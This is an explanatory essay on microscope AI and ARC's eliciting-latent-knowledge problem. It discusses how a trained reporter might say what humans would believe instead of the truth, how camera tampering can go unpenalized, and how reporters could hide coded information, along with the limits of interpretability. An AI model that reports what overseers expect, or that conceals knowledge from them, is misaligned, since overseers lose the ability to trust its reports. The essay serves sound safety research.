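# Microscope AI and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

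## Microscope AI, latent knowledge and the link between them

Microscope AI is a proposal for using a very capable machine-learning model without letting it act in the world. Researchers train the model to predict data, study its internal workings to find out what it has learned, and then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the same kind of model to report facts it uses for its predictions when people cannot verify the report. Microscope AI came out of work on visualising neural networks, and ELK came out of theoretical work on training methods that might reward convincing falsehoods.

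Microscope AI and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge both arise from the way developers make neural networks. Developers choose an architecture, a data set and a training objective. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, in small steps that improve its score. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. For any input, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the weights can print out all the activations, but knowing what they stand for is much harder. Researchers once trained a small network to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and understood only in retrospect that it had solved the task with a Fourier transform. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of how much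 a network's method can differ from the one a person would use.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal variables and their causal effects produce its outputs. Most people in the field want to use it to find faults in models or control them. But Sharkey and colleagues also describe the idea behind microscope AI, which is that if an AI system outperforms the tools scientists have designed in some field, it probably represents something about the world that the scientists don't yet know. A network that predicts how proteins fold is the obvious candidate.

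### Using a model as a microscope

The best-known early statement of the proposal is a second-hand account by Evan Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. It gives Hubinger's understanding of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and warns that the wording is Hubinger's own interpretation. Olah replied in the comments that the account was pretty accurate. He credited Nick Cammarata with coining the term and said that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

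According to Hubinger, Olah complained that people who worry about AI safety had more or less accepted that somebody must build agents, meaning systems that take actions in the world, even though they thought agents dangerous. Olah proposed instead to train a model only to predict, on a large body of data, then use interpretability tools to work out what it has learned, so that people can use those insights to decide how to act. He preferred this because he thought agents trained by trial and reward have a much wider range of possible accidents than models that only learn to predict. In some versions of the plan, people also first check that the predictor isn't running a search for plans of its own. That may be hard to rule out, since a good enough model of the world can work out things like a person's best move in a given situation, which may itself require a search.

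A microscope in this sense lets people learn from the knowledge inside a model, while an oracle is a system that people question and whose answers they use. Google Translate works like an oracle, taking in a sentence and returning a translation. The corresponding microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate implicitly contains. A linguist could use it to study the languages without needing the translations.

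A small working case of this existed before the term became known. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, described a tool for designing typefaces, built on a model that had learned from more than 50 thousand fonts. The model turns 40 numbers into a picture of a letter with 4,096 pixels. To find out what the model has learned about boldness, the tool averages the 40 numbers over a group of bold fonts, does the same for a group of ordinary ones, and subtracts:

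$$v_{\text{bold}} = \text{mean}(\text{bold fonts}) - \text{mean}(\text{ordinary fonts})$$

Adding a little of $v_{\text{bold}}$ to the numbers for any other font makes that font bolder, roughly as a skilled designer would. In a capital A, for instance, the crossbar moves down, which keeps the enclosed space open and the letter legible. No programmer wrote that rule, but a user can learn it from the model by playing with the tool.

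The same essay gives an early warning that the label people put on a direction inside a model may be only partly right. In some models of faces, adding the "smile" vector makes the faces smile but also makes them look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training photographs. Anyone can see this error by looking at the faces, but most of the difficulty discussed below comes from cases where nobody can see the error.

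Hubinger reports that Olah thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents and put more weight on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before its release. The hope was that either the machine-learning field might change its priorities, or a group of developers with a strong lead could stay with microscopes for a while. Olah also guessed that models' readability would vary as they improved. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones are messier because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Models closer to human ability have crisper concepts again. Past human level, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien and take more and more effort to learn. This would make microscope AI harder to use on the models from which people could learn the most.

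By 2025 the term was being used for something more modest. Sharkey and colleagues apply it to any project that trains a network to model a data set and then uses interpretability techniques to learn which patterns, perhaps new ones, the network has found. They argue for doing this in science because conventional data analysis relies on human assumptions, usually treats relationships as linear and copes badly with very large and mixed data sets. Neural networks, they say, have none of these limits but have been too opaque to learn from. Their examples include chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters, facial features in mugshots that sway judges, and visible features of immune cells that predict which proteins the cells make. They add that few scientists can do this at present, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the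 subject itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, also treats interpretability as a way to learn from a model as well as to audit it, but calls manual inspection of a model's parts impractical at current sizes. The original proposal asked people to give up building agents, which neither review does. Its safety case therefore depends on whether people can learn enough from the inside of a model to do without its actions.

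Microscope AI uses a model as an instrument for studying whatever its training data describe. It can be confused with the "microscope" in *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (Waters, 2025), which reports on tools Anthropic uses to study its Claude models themselves by tracing the computations inside them.

### The diamond and the camera

ELK got its name and its standard example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them.

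The core of the system is a predictor, a model trained only to predict observations. It takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the outcomes in samples of predicted footage look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

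Some of these sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but the powerful ones are not. One complicated plan might stop the thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predicted footage looks equally good either way, so the search does not favor the plan that protects the diamond. This can happen without any part of the system intending to deceive.

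But the predictor must represent the difference somehow. To forecast the footage correctly under the second plan, it has to work out that the camera will stop showing the real room, and what it will show from then on. The latent knowledge of the title is information about the diamond that the predictor uses to make its prediction but that never appears on the screen. The owner could install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues think is sensible, though they don't want to depend on it. A more capable system may find plans that fool all the sensors at once, and they think a world in which people keep adding sensors against their own AI systems would be unstable. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

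A component called the reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. Its makers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened. This training could produce two quite different reporters. Here $z$ is the predictor's internal state, $a$ is the actions, and $v$ is the past and predicted footage.

The direct translator computes its answer from $z$, putting what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. Suppose the predictor represents what occupies every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the matching human description, though the translation rule may be far more complicated for other concepts. Under the tampering plan, it answers that the diamond is gone.

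The human simulator uses only the actions $a$ and the footage $v$ to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and it outputs that belief as its answer. Under the tampering plan, a person would see a diamond, so the simulator answers that the diamond is there. On every training case where people judged correctly, the two reporters give the same answer and so get the same training score.

All of this depends on the word "know", and Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of it. They give informal criteria instead. The question must be about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track that thing, and the tracking must be part of why the model predicts well. The diamond easily meets these conditions. A solution to ELK would be a modified model and training procedure that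 use about as much computation as the original, predict about as well, and never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

They also restrict the problem to what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting clear answers to questions people already understand, without requiring the model to explain new concepts. In one of their examples, a model attributes flu to viruses, while the people overseeing it attribute flu to miasma, or bad air. Under narrow elicitation, the model doesn't have to teach them about viruses, only to answer plain questions truthfully, such as whether someone has swapped the diamond for a fake.

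### Where the two projects meet

Someone using microscope AI would want to learn about the virus above all. Microscope AI is therefore more demanding than narrow ELK in one respect, because its aim is to find concepts that people lack. It can be less demanding in another, because a biologist who finds a new pattern inside a model can often test it in the laboratory before anyone relies on it, while the owner of the vault has only the camera to go by, which the plan has corrupted.

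Both microscope AI and ELK aim to obtain facts that a model uses and that people cannot check for themselves, at least when they need them. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of microscope AI in terms close to ELK's, as extracting latent knowledge from AI systems so that people can better model the world. Inspecting a model's internals could also help with ELK. Christiano and colleagues point out that if one neuron in the predictor represented whether the diamond is in the room, people could look at the neuron and would not need to train a reporter. However, they worry that the neuron might instead represent whether a human thinks there is a diamond.

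The claim that a neuron represents the diamond is an interpretation, a hypothesis that some part of a network's internal state stands for a given thing in the world. An interpretation can be false even when it fits every case anyone has examined. Researchers arrive at interpretations in two ways. They can take the network apart and ask what each part does, which is the only option when they don't yet have the concept they are looking for. Or they can start with a familiar concept, such as the diamond's presence, and look for the part that matches it. For the second approach, they usually use a probe, a small and often linear model that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. People who label footage "diamond" or "no diamond" and fit a probe to the labels have in effect trained a very small reporter. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, which may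 or may not be the variables the network itself computes with.

Researchers disagree about how much assurance to demand of such a reading. A worst-case guarantee means that a method works however the predictor represents its knowledge, including in ways that nobody considers likely. ARC set itself this standard because it feared that methods which work on systems of about human ability would break down soon afterwards, with little warning. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a solution is possible. An average-case guarantee means that a method is right at a known rate over a stated distribution of models and questions, as when a probe has given the right answer about the diamond in 99 of every 100 vaults of a certain type.

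ARC found a counterexample to each training method in its 2021 report. Each counterexample is a predictor that could exist, whether or not it is likely, for which the method may produce a reporter that answers falsely even though the predictor's own computation contains the truth. Do these counterexamples also apply when people read a model's internals without training a reporter? And if no method works in the worst case, what weaker guarantee would be good enough to act on, and for which uses of the knowledge?

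## Why training a model to report its knowledge can fail

Christiano and colleagues test ideas for training a reporter through a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a predictor for which the method might fail. The builder says what a truthful reporter would do with that predictor. The breaker then describes an untruthful reporter that would do at least as well in training. The builder can object that the breaker's scenario contradicts itself, or that the method would find the truthful reporter anyway. If the objection fails, the builder must propose a new method. Nobody has to train anything, so the players can go through many methods in the time one experiment would take.

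The predictor only has to be possible, so Christiano and colleagues usually pick a simple one that works as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Some variables stand for what the camera shows, and others for hidden things such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor does inference, which means it uses the actions and the first part of the footage to compute probabilities for the hidden variables and then for the rest of the footage. The labelers of the training data also have a Bayes net, with different variables. The direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the labelers' variables, while the human simulator does inference in the labelers' net.

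Real networks are messier than a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues think this may affect when problems appear, but they doubt that it makes truthful reporting any easier. They also think it would be odd for a method to work on real networks but fail on something as simple as a Bayes net. But a method that relied on some regularity of trained networks would fail in the game even if every network ever trained had that regularity, because the breaker can describe one that doesn't.

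To win, the breaker has to show that the model gives a plainly wrong answer although it knows better. This requires three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what their words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is clearly theft, but replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case.
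- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event took place.

A plan that puts a convincing fake on the pedestal meets all three conditions if the reporter answers that the real diamond is still there.

### Better training data

The simplest method, already described, is to train on cases that people understand, such as those in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The breaker replies with the human simulator, which does as well on these cases as the direct translator. Mistakes in the labels make training even more likely to produce the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator doesn't. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains, after one wrong label the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the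 data, but the rule "tell what the questioner thinks is the truth" does.

Christiano and colleagues mostly leave labelling errors aside. They think people could make such errors rare enough, for example by penalizing only answers they are confident are wrong. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well in training.

People might be able to label harder cases if they had more information. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers adding cameras or microphones and showing people their readings before they answer, without requiring the predictor to predict those readings. But the reporter may learn to predict them too, and then answer as a person who had seen them would.

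The person who made the plan is a more promising source of labels. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator comes up with flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer comes up with 12, 17 and 90, checks for those, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

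The breaker answers with a more thorough simulator that checks for all hundred flaws. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. So the two reporters again do equally well on the training data. They give different answers later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on something people don't know. The attack might exploit a fact about transistors that lets an innocent-looking series of operations corrupt the camera's memory. An operator who didn't know this fact could have produced such an attack only by luck.

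The builder can try to fix this by improving what people know. AI assistants could help them run experiments and test new hypotheses until the operator understands transistors well enough to use the attack and label it. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are capable and honest, but object that science may be a less efficient way to acquire some knowledge than gradient descent. Gradient descent changes a model in whatever way improves its predictions, while science proceeds by changes that people understand, and either may be more efficient for a given piece of knowledge. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structures of proteins, might well take far fewer resources to train than a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

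This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, the predictor may learn things that people can't, even with their assistants. A reporter that answers from the best understanding people can reach within the limit would then pass every training case but miss an attack that relied on what only the predictor had learned. Christiano and colleagues concede that the builder would win this round with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, but they didn't have one.

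Imitative generalization is a proposal to skip the science and have people adopt the most predictive model directly. It would search for the change to people's picture of the world that lets them predict best, giving them knowledge comparable to the predictor's using about the same resources. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", or it may keep those labels while changing what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted it could predict the footage very well without knowing how to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

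An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's concepts don't correspond to human concepts in any simple way. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to suggest solutions, lists arbitrarily severe mismatches among the features that make ELK hard. Christiano and colleagues describe several kinds. A predictor might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, a picture they consider useful but unlikely. Or it might work at a higher level than people do, forecasting the long-run course of a society from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messier mismatches, where the predictor's concepts can't be described as simply higher-level or lower-level than human ones. In 2021, they could recognize only some of the structure inside large language models. They thought such models might or might not reason mostly with human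 concepts that researchers hadn't yet located.

Christiano and colleagues think there is still hope when there is a mismatch. If aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, although working out the rules from scratch could have taken tens of thousands. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. But they want a procedure that can recognize the correspondence for any predictor, and they don't have one. Without it, the builder still has only what they started with, a model that makes excellent predictions and a set of labelled easy cases.

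### Penalties on the human simulator

If the training data can't separate the two reporters, the builder can try to separate them by how they work. The usual way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the labelled questions} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator score equally on the first term, so training should favor whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder therefore looks for a feature that the human simulator needs but the direct translator doesn't.

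A penalty on complexity can stop favoring the direct translator over the human simulator as the predictor grows. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, but the size of that model is fixed. The direct translator only needs to say how each human concept appears in the predictor, but this translation can become longer than the model of people as the predictor gets larger and its concepts get further from ours.

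Christiano and colleagues work this out in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with three live neighbors comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step. In their example, the grid is the entire physical world. The predictor represents it cell by cell, as a probability distribution over histories of the grid that obey the rules. People never see cells. They observe only the total number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and from these counts they have inferred that the world contains a few types of object. An object of type D, for instance, has size 5 and moves diagonally. (Players of the game know it as a glider.)

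Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator doesn't need that pattern. It works out the counts that people would observe and then applies their rules about objects, such as how a D moves and how often an active region gives off a D.

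With larger objects, the translator's description gets longer because it has to include every cell in an object's pattern. Its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, $n$. Christiano and colleagues expect the description of how objects behave to grow more slowly than $n$. Saying that a large object moves diagonally takes no more words than saying that a small one does. With large enough objects, the human simulator is the shorter program and a complexity penalty selects it. They expect the same for running time, since the translator has to check every cell, while people's observations get coarser as the objects get larger.

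These rates of growth are assumptions. For example, a large pattern with a lot of repetition could have a short description. The Game of Life example therefore shows that translation can be more complex than simulation in a world simple enough to write down, but not how often this would happen. Christiano and colleagues claim only that it's possible.

A penalty on computation time does better against the breaker. To answer even one question, the human simulator must do inference in the whole human model, while the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The breaker replies by supposing that the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, so that almost any answer requires looking at a great many of them, and that the training questions need only easy inference in the human model. Some inference, such as recovering an encrypted message, is too hard for any reporter,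 but it would defeat the direct translator as well. The builder would need training questions that take the simulator a lot of computation and for which translation is the fastest shortcut. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that somebody will construct such a data set.

A builder could also penalize reporters for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor must work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on the finished footage may be a human simulator. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "no diamond" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the rip reveals the theft on camera.

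But the predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what will happen. A careful thief might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty on computation time favors it, and the reporter will say that the diamond is safe without checking whether it will be stolen.

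The next idea is to penalize reporters that work with too many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a translator of Chinese whom you suspect of making things up. You play a recording in Japanese or Klingon, and if the translator still gives a fluent translation, the translator is a fake. Similarly, a direct translator should produce nonsense when someone rearranges the predictor's internal variables, while the human simulator will work as before because it needs only the footage.

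A fake translator who knew about the test could learn to recognize Chinese and talk gibberish on hearing anything else. Similarly, a reporter could store a description of the correct predictor, check for it, and simulate a person only if the check succeeds. Storing the description makes the reporter more complex, which the builder can penalize too. But even a very large predictor can have a short description. The Game of Life, for example, has only three rules but can have any number of cells. However, a predictor of the real world also has to represent the world's initial state, including everything it has learned about human psychology, and that description can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the method work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

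### Strange correlations

All the penalties so far apply to one situation at a time. A builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many situations and penalize patterns that make no sense. If two situations are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could have seen it, the reporter is probably simulating a person.

Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault's AI prevents it. Over some set of possible plans, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond merely looks safe. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Some of these plans have an inconspicuous property $X$, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor has learned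 what $X$ does. For plans with $X$, it puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance of a safe diamond at 1%, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People can notice $X$ but don't know that it matters, so they would still put each chance at 1%.

The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and the explanation from the people. When the footage shows a diamond, people think tampering and a successful defense equally likely, so the simulator reports

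$$P(\text{tampering} \mid X) = \underbrace{50\%}_{\text{people, on seeing a diamond}} \times \underbrace{50\%}_{\text{predictor: the diamond looks safe}} = 25\%$$

and it reports about 25% for a safe diamond by the same calculation.

| Probability given $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Both, as reported | about 0.5% | less than 1% |
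| Both, if the two were unrelated | about 0.5% | about 6% |

People can't tell from the first two rows which reporter is right, since they don't know what $X$ does. But the last two rows look odd for the human simulator, which almost never reports tampering and a safe diamond together. This is because either one is enough to explain the picture, so a person who has accepted one doesn't need the other. The direct translator's answers don't show this pattern. The two events might be related for ordinary reasons, perhaps because the AI only has the resources to attempt one of them, but the simulator's answers will still be more negatively correlated than the translator's. So the builder can penalize negative correlations in cases like this one.

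The breaker responds with a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers, finds pairs of events whose correlation would reveal that it is simulating a human, and adjusts the probabilities in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the footage. To do this, the reporter has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe given $X$. Running the predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation, perhaps more than direct translation. But a model of intermediate size may be enough. If the human model has size $N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, a model of size $2N$ could catch many of the errors people make while using almost no computation compared with direct translation.

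Christiano and colleagues call the general form of this argument "very far from watertight." They think it is quite possible that some consistency check makes lying take much more computation than translating.

### What outsiders proposed

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas on the builder's side. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. A proposal won a prize if ARC thought it overcame every counterexample listed up to that point. The main families of proposals covered about 90% of the submissions, and ARC described a counterexample to each family.

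Because the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But a reporter can earn that reward by randomizing. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage and picks one, using the predictor's state as a random seed. Its answers then depend on the details of that state but have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

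Random answers shouldn't be useful, so other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. The two AIs could then develop a code in which the reporter hides information in its choice of words. If the builder allows only short, consistent answers, the reporter could still hide information in its answers about anything the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Footage can also leave open whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the answer to that question may become part of the code.

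Another prize-winning idea used continuity. In a series of robberies, the thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. Hardly anything has changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe." A builder could penalize reporters for changing their answers abruptly when the predictor's state has barely changed. This fails if the predictor stores its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes the world it describes, so the direct translator would also have to change its answer abruptly.

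Entrants also proposed several other tests and training schemes:

- One could test whether another model can easily adapt the reporter to predict human behavior. But a human simulator could be scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it is harder than modeling people from scratch, and the scrambled version may still be simpler than a direct translator.
- One could alter the predictor's state just enough to change one answer, rerun the later steps, and check that the reporter's other answers change sensibly. A bad reporter could treat one part of the state as a signal, read the alteration as a coded "what if", and answer as a person would under that supposition.
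- One could begin with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest option, and update the reporter in small steps as the predictor grows. But the predictor may at some point acquire a second and quite different way of modeling the world, as if it had thought in cells and now began to think in gliders. Adding a human simulator for the new part may then be easier than adding a translator.

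Most of these replies assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state. To defeat the better versions of the proposal about a second AI, the breaker must also assume that there is an efficient way to encode information in a plausible description of the world, which the Alignment Research Center counted as a substantive assumption. A defeated proposal is still progress if it forces the breaker to assume more, because it fails in fewer of the situations that might actually arise.

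### What ARC claimed

ARC claimed that none of the methods it had examined works in the worst case, but it didn't claim that no such method exists. Christiano thought a solution was about as likely to exist as not, and gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He and his colleagues had at first thought that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental difficulty lay behind the many technical ones. They also didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured such a difficulty.

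They also said little about how likely the failures are. In the follow-up on extra sensors, Christiano wrote that he was claiming only that the failures were possible, not estimating their probability. So someone can accept every counterexample and still expect a simple method to work on the models that companies actually build.

The analysis may be too optimistic in one respect, because it deals almost entirely with ontology mismatch in predictors that do straightforward inference. A predictor might also train a smaller model to help make its prediction, for instance to simulate the objects in a room more quickly. The smaller model could contain knowledge that the reporter can reach only by solving ELK again for that model. Christiano and colleagues were so unsure how hard this would be that they put ontology mismatch at anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

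"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a fallback strategy for someone handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters on different data with different combinations of penalties, and reject a plan if even one reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is probably not simulating a person, so one truthful reporter among many could be enough. This reasoning fails if training rewards any of the reporters for sounding alarming or for disagreeing with the rest. The paper says the strategy might well work for ontology mismatch in practice, but would almost certainly break down for large models that do their own learning or planning.

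## The case that reading a model's internals meets the same failures

The methods described so far all train a reporter, and that training can produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator. Researchers might try to avoid this by skipping the reporter and studying the predictor until they understand how it forecasts the footage, then reading off whether the diamond is in the vault. Microscope AI relies entirely on this kind of reading. But Christiano and colleagues think that interpretability and training a reporter are "extremely closely related" approaches to ELK, and that the same cases are hard for both. Their argument depends on how complicated interpretations have to become, and on how researchers (or the tools they build) decide which interpretations are correct.

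### From one neuron to the whole network

An interpretation of the vault's predictor is in effect a function that takes the predictor's internal state $z$ and answers a question such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A reporter that answers only this question is the same kind of function. Training finds such a function by adjusting it until its answers fit people's labels, while a researcher may find one by analyzing the network's parts. Either way, people have to decide whether to trust its answers about vaults they can't check.

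If a single neuron is active exactly when the diamond is in the room, both approaches find it easily. Researchers can go through the neurons by hand, and a training run that penalizes using many neurons will pick out the same one. Such a simple interpretation deserves some trust because it is unlikely to match people's labels by chance. Suppose the state consists of 10,000 neurons that are each on or off, and people have labelled 1,000 vaults. There are only 20,000 one-neuron interpretations, since "on" can mean either "diamond" or "no diamond". A neuron that switched on and off at random would match all the labels with probability $2^{-1000}$, so a neuron that does match them almost certainly has something to do with the diamond. It might still represent whether a person would think there is a diamond, but Christiano and colleagues think researchers might be able to rule this out by looking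 at how the neuron relates to others.

Now suppose that no small group of neurons tracks the diamond, and that its presence is a very complicated function of the whole state. Researchers then have to consider complicated functions, which vastly outnumber simple ones. If they allow every function of the 10,000 neurons, the 1,000 labels don't constrain the answers for unlabelled states, because for any choice of those answers, some function gives them and also fits every label. A set of interpretations rich enough to include the direct translator will therefore also include a great many inventions. Christiano and colleagues write that in such cases a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for.

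They think the worst cases are those where the translation is more complex than the predictor. This can happen in the Game of Life, whose rules are much shorter than a description of its larger objects. If an interpretation contains more information than the network it describes, the answers may come from the interpretation rather than the network.

### Testing an interpretation by intervening

Besides checking for a match with labels, interpretability researchers usually change the part of the state that supposedly represents the diamond and see whether the network's predictions change accordingly.

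Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, such as "work out whether the diamond is in the room, then use that to predict the footage", and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, perhaps one vault with a diamond and one without. In the first run, the researcher replaces the value of the "diamond" variable with its value from the second run and lets the network finish. The network's output should then match the algorithm's output after the same replacement. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

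Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any network then matches any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that for every output there are activations that lead to it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, do the algorithm's work itself, and then pick activations that make the network produce the required output. Even language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, passed the test perfectly. Like the complicated map, the human simulator does its own inference instead of relying on the predictor's.

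*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical discussion of the same result, points out that these maps guarantee perfect control over the network for the algorithm's own what-if questions. Anyone who rejects the maps therefore needs a reason other than how well the interventions work.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, in which each variable is a weighted sum of activations. The theorem doesn't apply to these. But growing evidence suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. Once researchers allow more complicated maps, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. A builder who penalizes complicated reporters faces a similar difficulty, because a strict penalty can exclude the direct translator and a lax one allows too many other reporters.

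Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an ordinary English language model is given an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A researcher defines a feature halfway between the neuron and this direction, then replaces the feature's value for "the man" with its value for "the woman". This also moves the model's state along the verb direction, which can change "is" to "are". This result suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, which no competent model of English does.

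They call this a parasite feature, and they found examples in real language models. Such a feature gets its values from one part of the network and its effects from another. An interpretation of "diamond" could similarly get its values from what people would believe and its effects from the part of the state that tracks the diamond itself. It could then pass every intervention test on vaults that people had judged correctly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that behaving correctly under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for an interpretation to be faithful.

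Even when researchers keep the test's standards fixed, more than one explanation may pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small trained networks and found many different circuits (parts of a network that carry out a task) that perfectly reproduced a network's behavior. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations. The explanations differed on which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was, and strict causal criteria didn't determine which was right.

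### A real feature with the wrong label

The danger in the vault is greater than these examples suggest, because the false interpretation may describe something the predictor does represent. To forecast scenes with people in them, a predictor needs a good model of what people believe, since their beliefs affect what they do. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could reuse this model and would need to learn very little about people itself. They mostly set this possibility aside, because a reporter that models people from scratch is a simpler counterexample and probably a harder one.

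However, the predictor's own model of people can mislead someone using a microscope. If that model contains a feature that means "a person would think the diamond is there", the human simulator problem can arise without anyone accidentally training a simulator. This feature is active in every labelled vault with a diamond and inactive in every labelled vault without one. It may be easier to find than a feature for the diamond itself if the predictor represents the physical world in an unfamiliar way but represents people's beliefs in people's own terms.

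Intervening on this feature would also have sensible effects. If a researcher switches it off, the predictor may forecast that the owner will call the police. This shows that the predictor uses the feature, but not which of the two meanings the feature has, because an obvious theft would also lead the owner to call the police. To separate the meanings, the researcher needs a case where the diamond is gone and nobody could tell, but people can't label those cases.

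The researcher can also check whether the feature has the right relationships with other features, such as one for "the camera is working". In an easy network, this may be enough to confirm what the feature represents. In a hard one, the other features need interpreting too, and the one read as "the camera is working" may really represent "a person would think the camera is working". A deceived person's beliefs about the vault can be consistent with each other, so the interpretations would support one another even if every feature represented what that person would believe.

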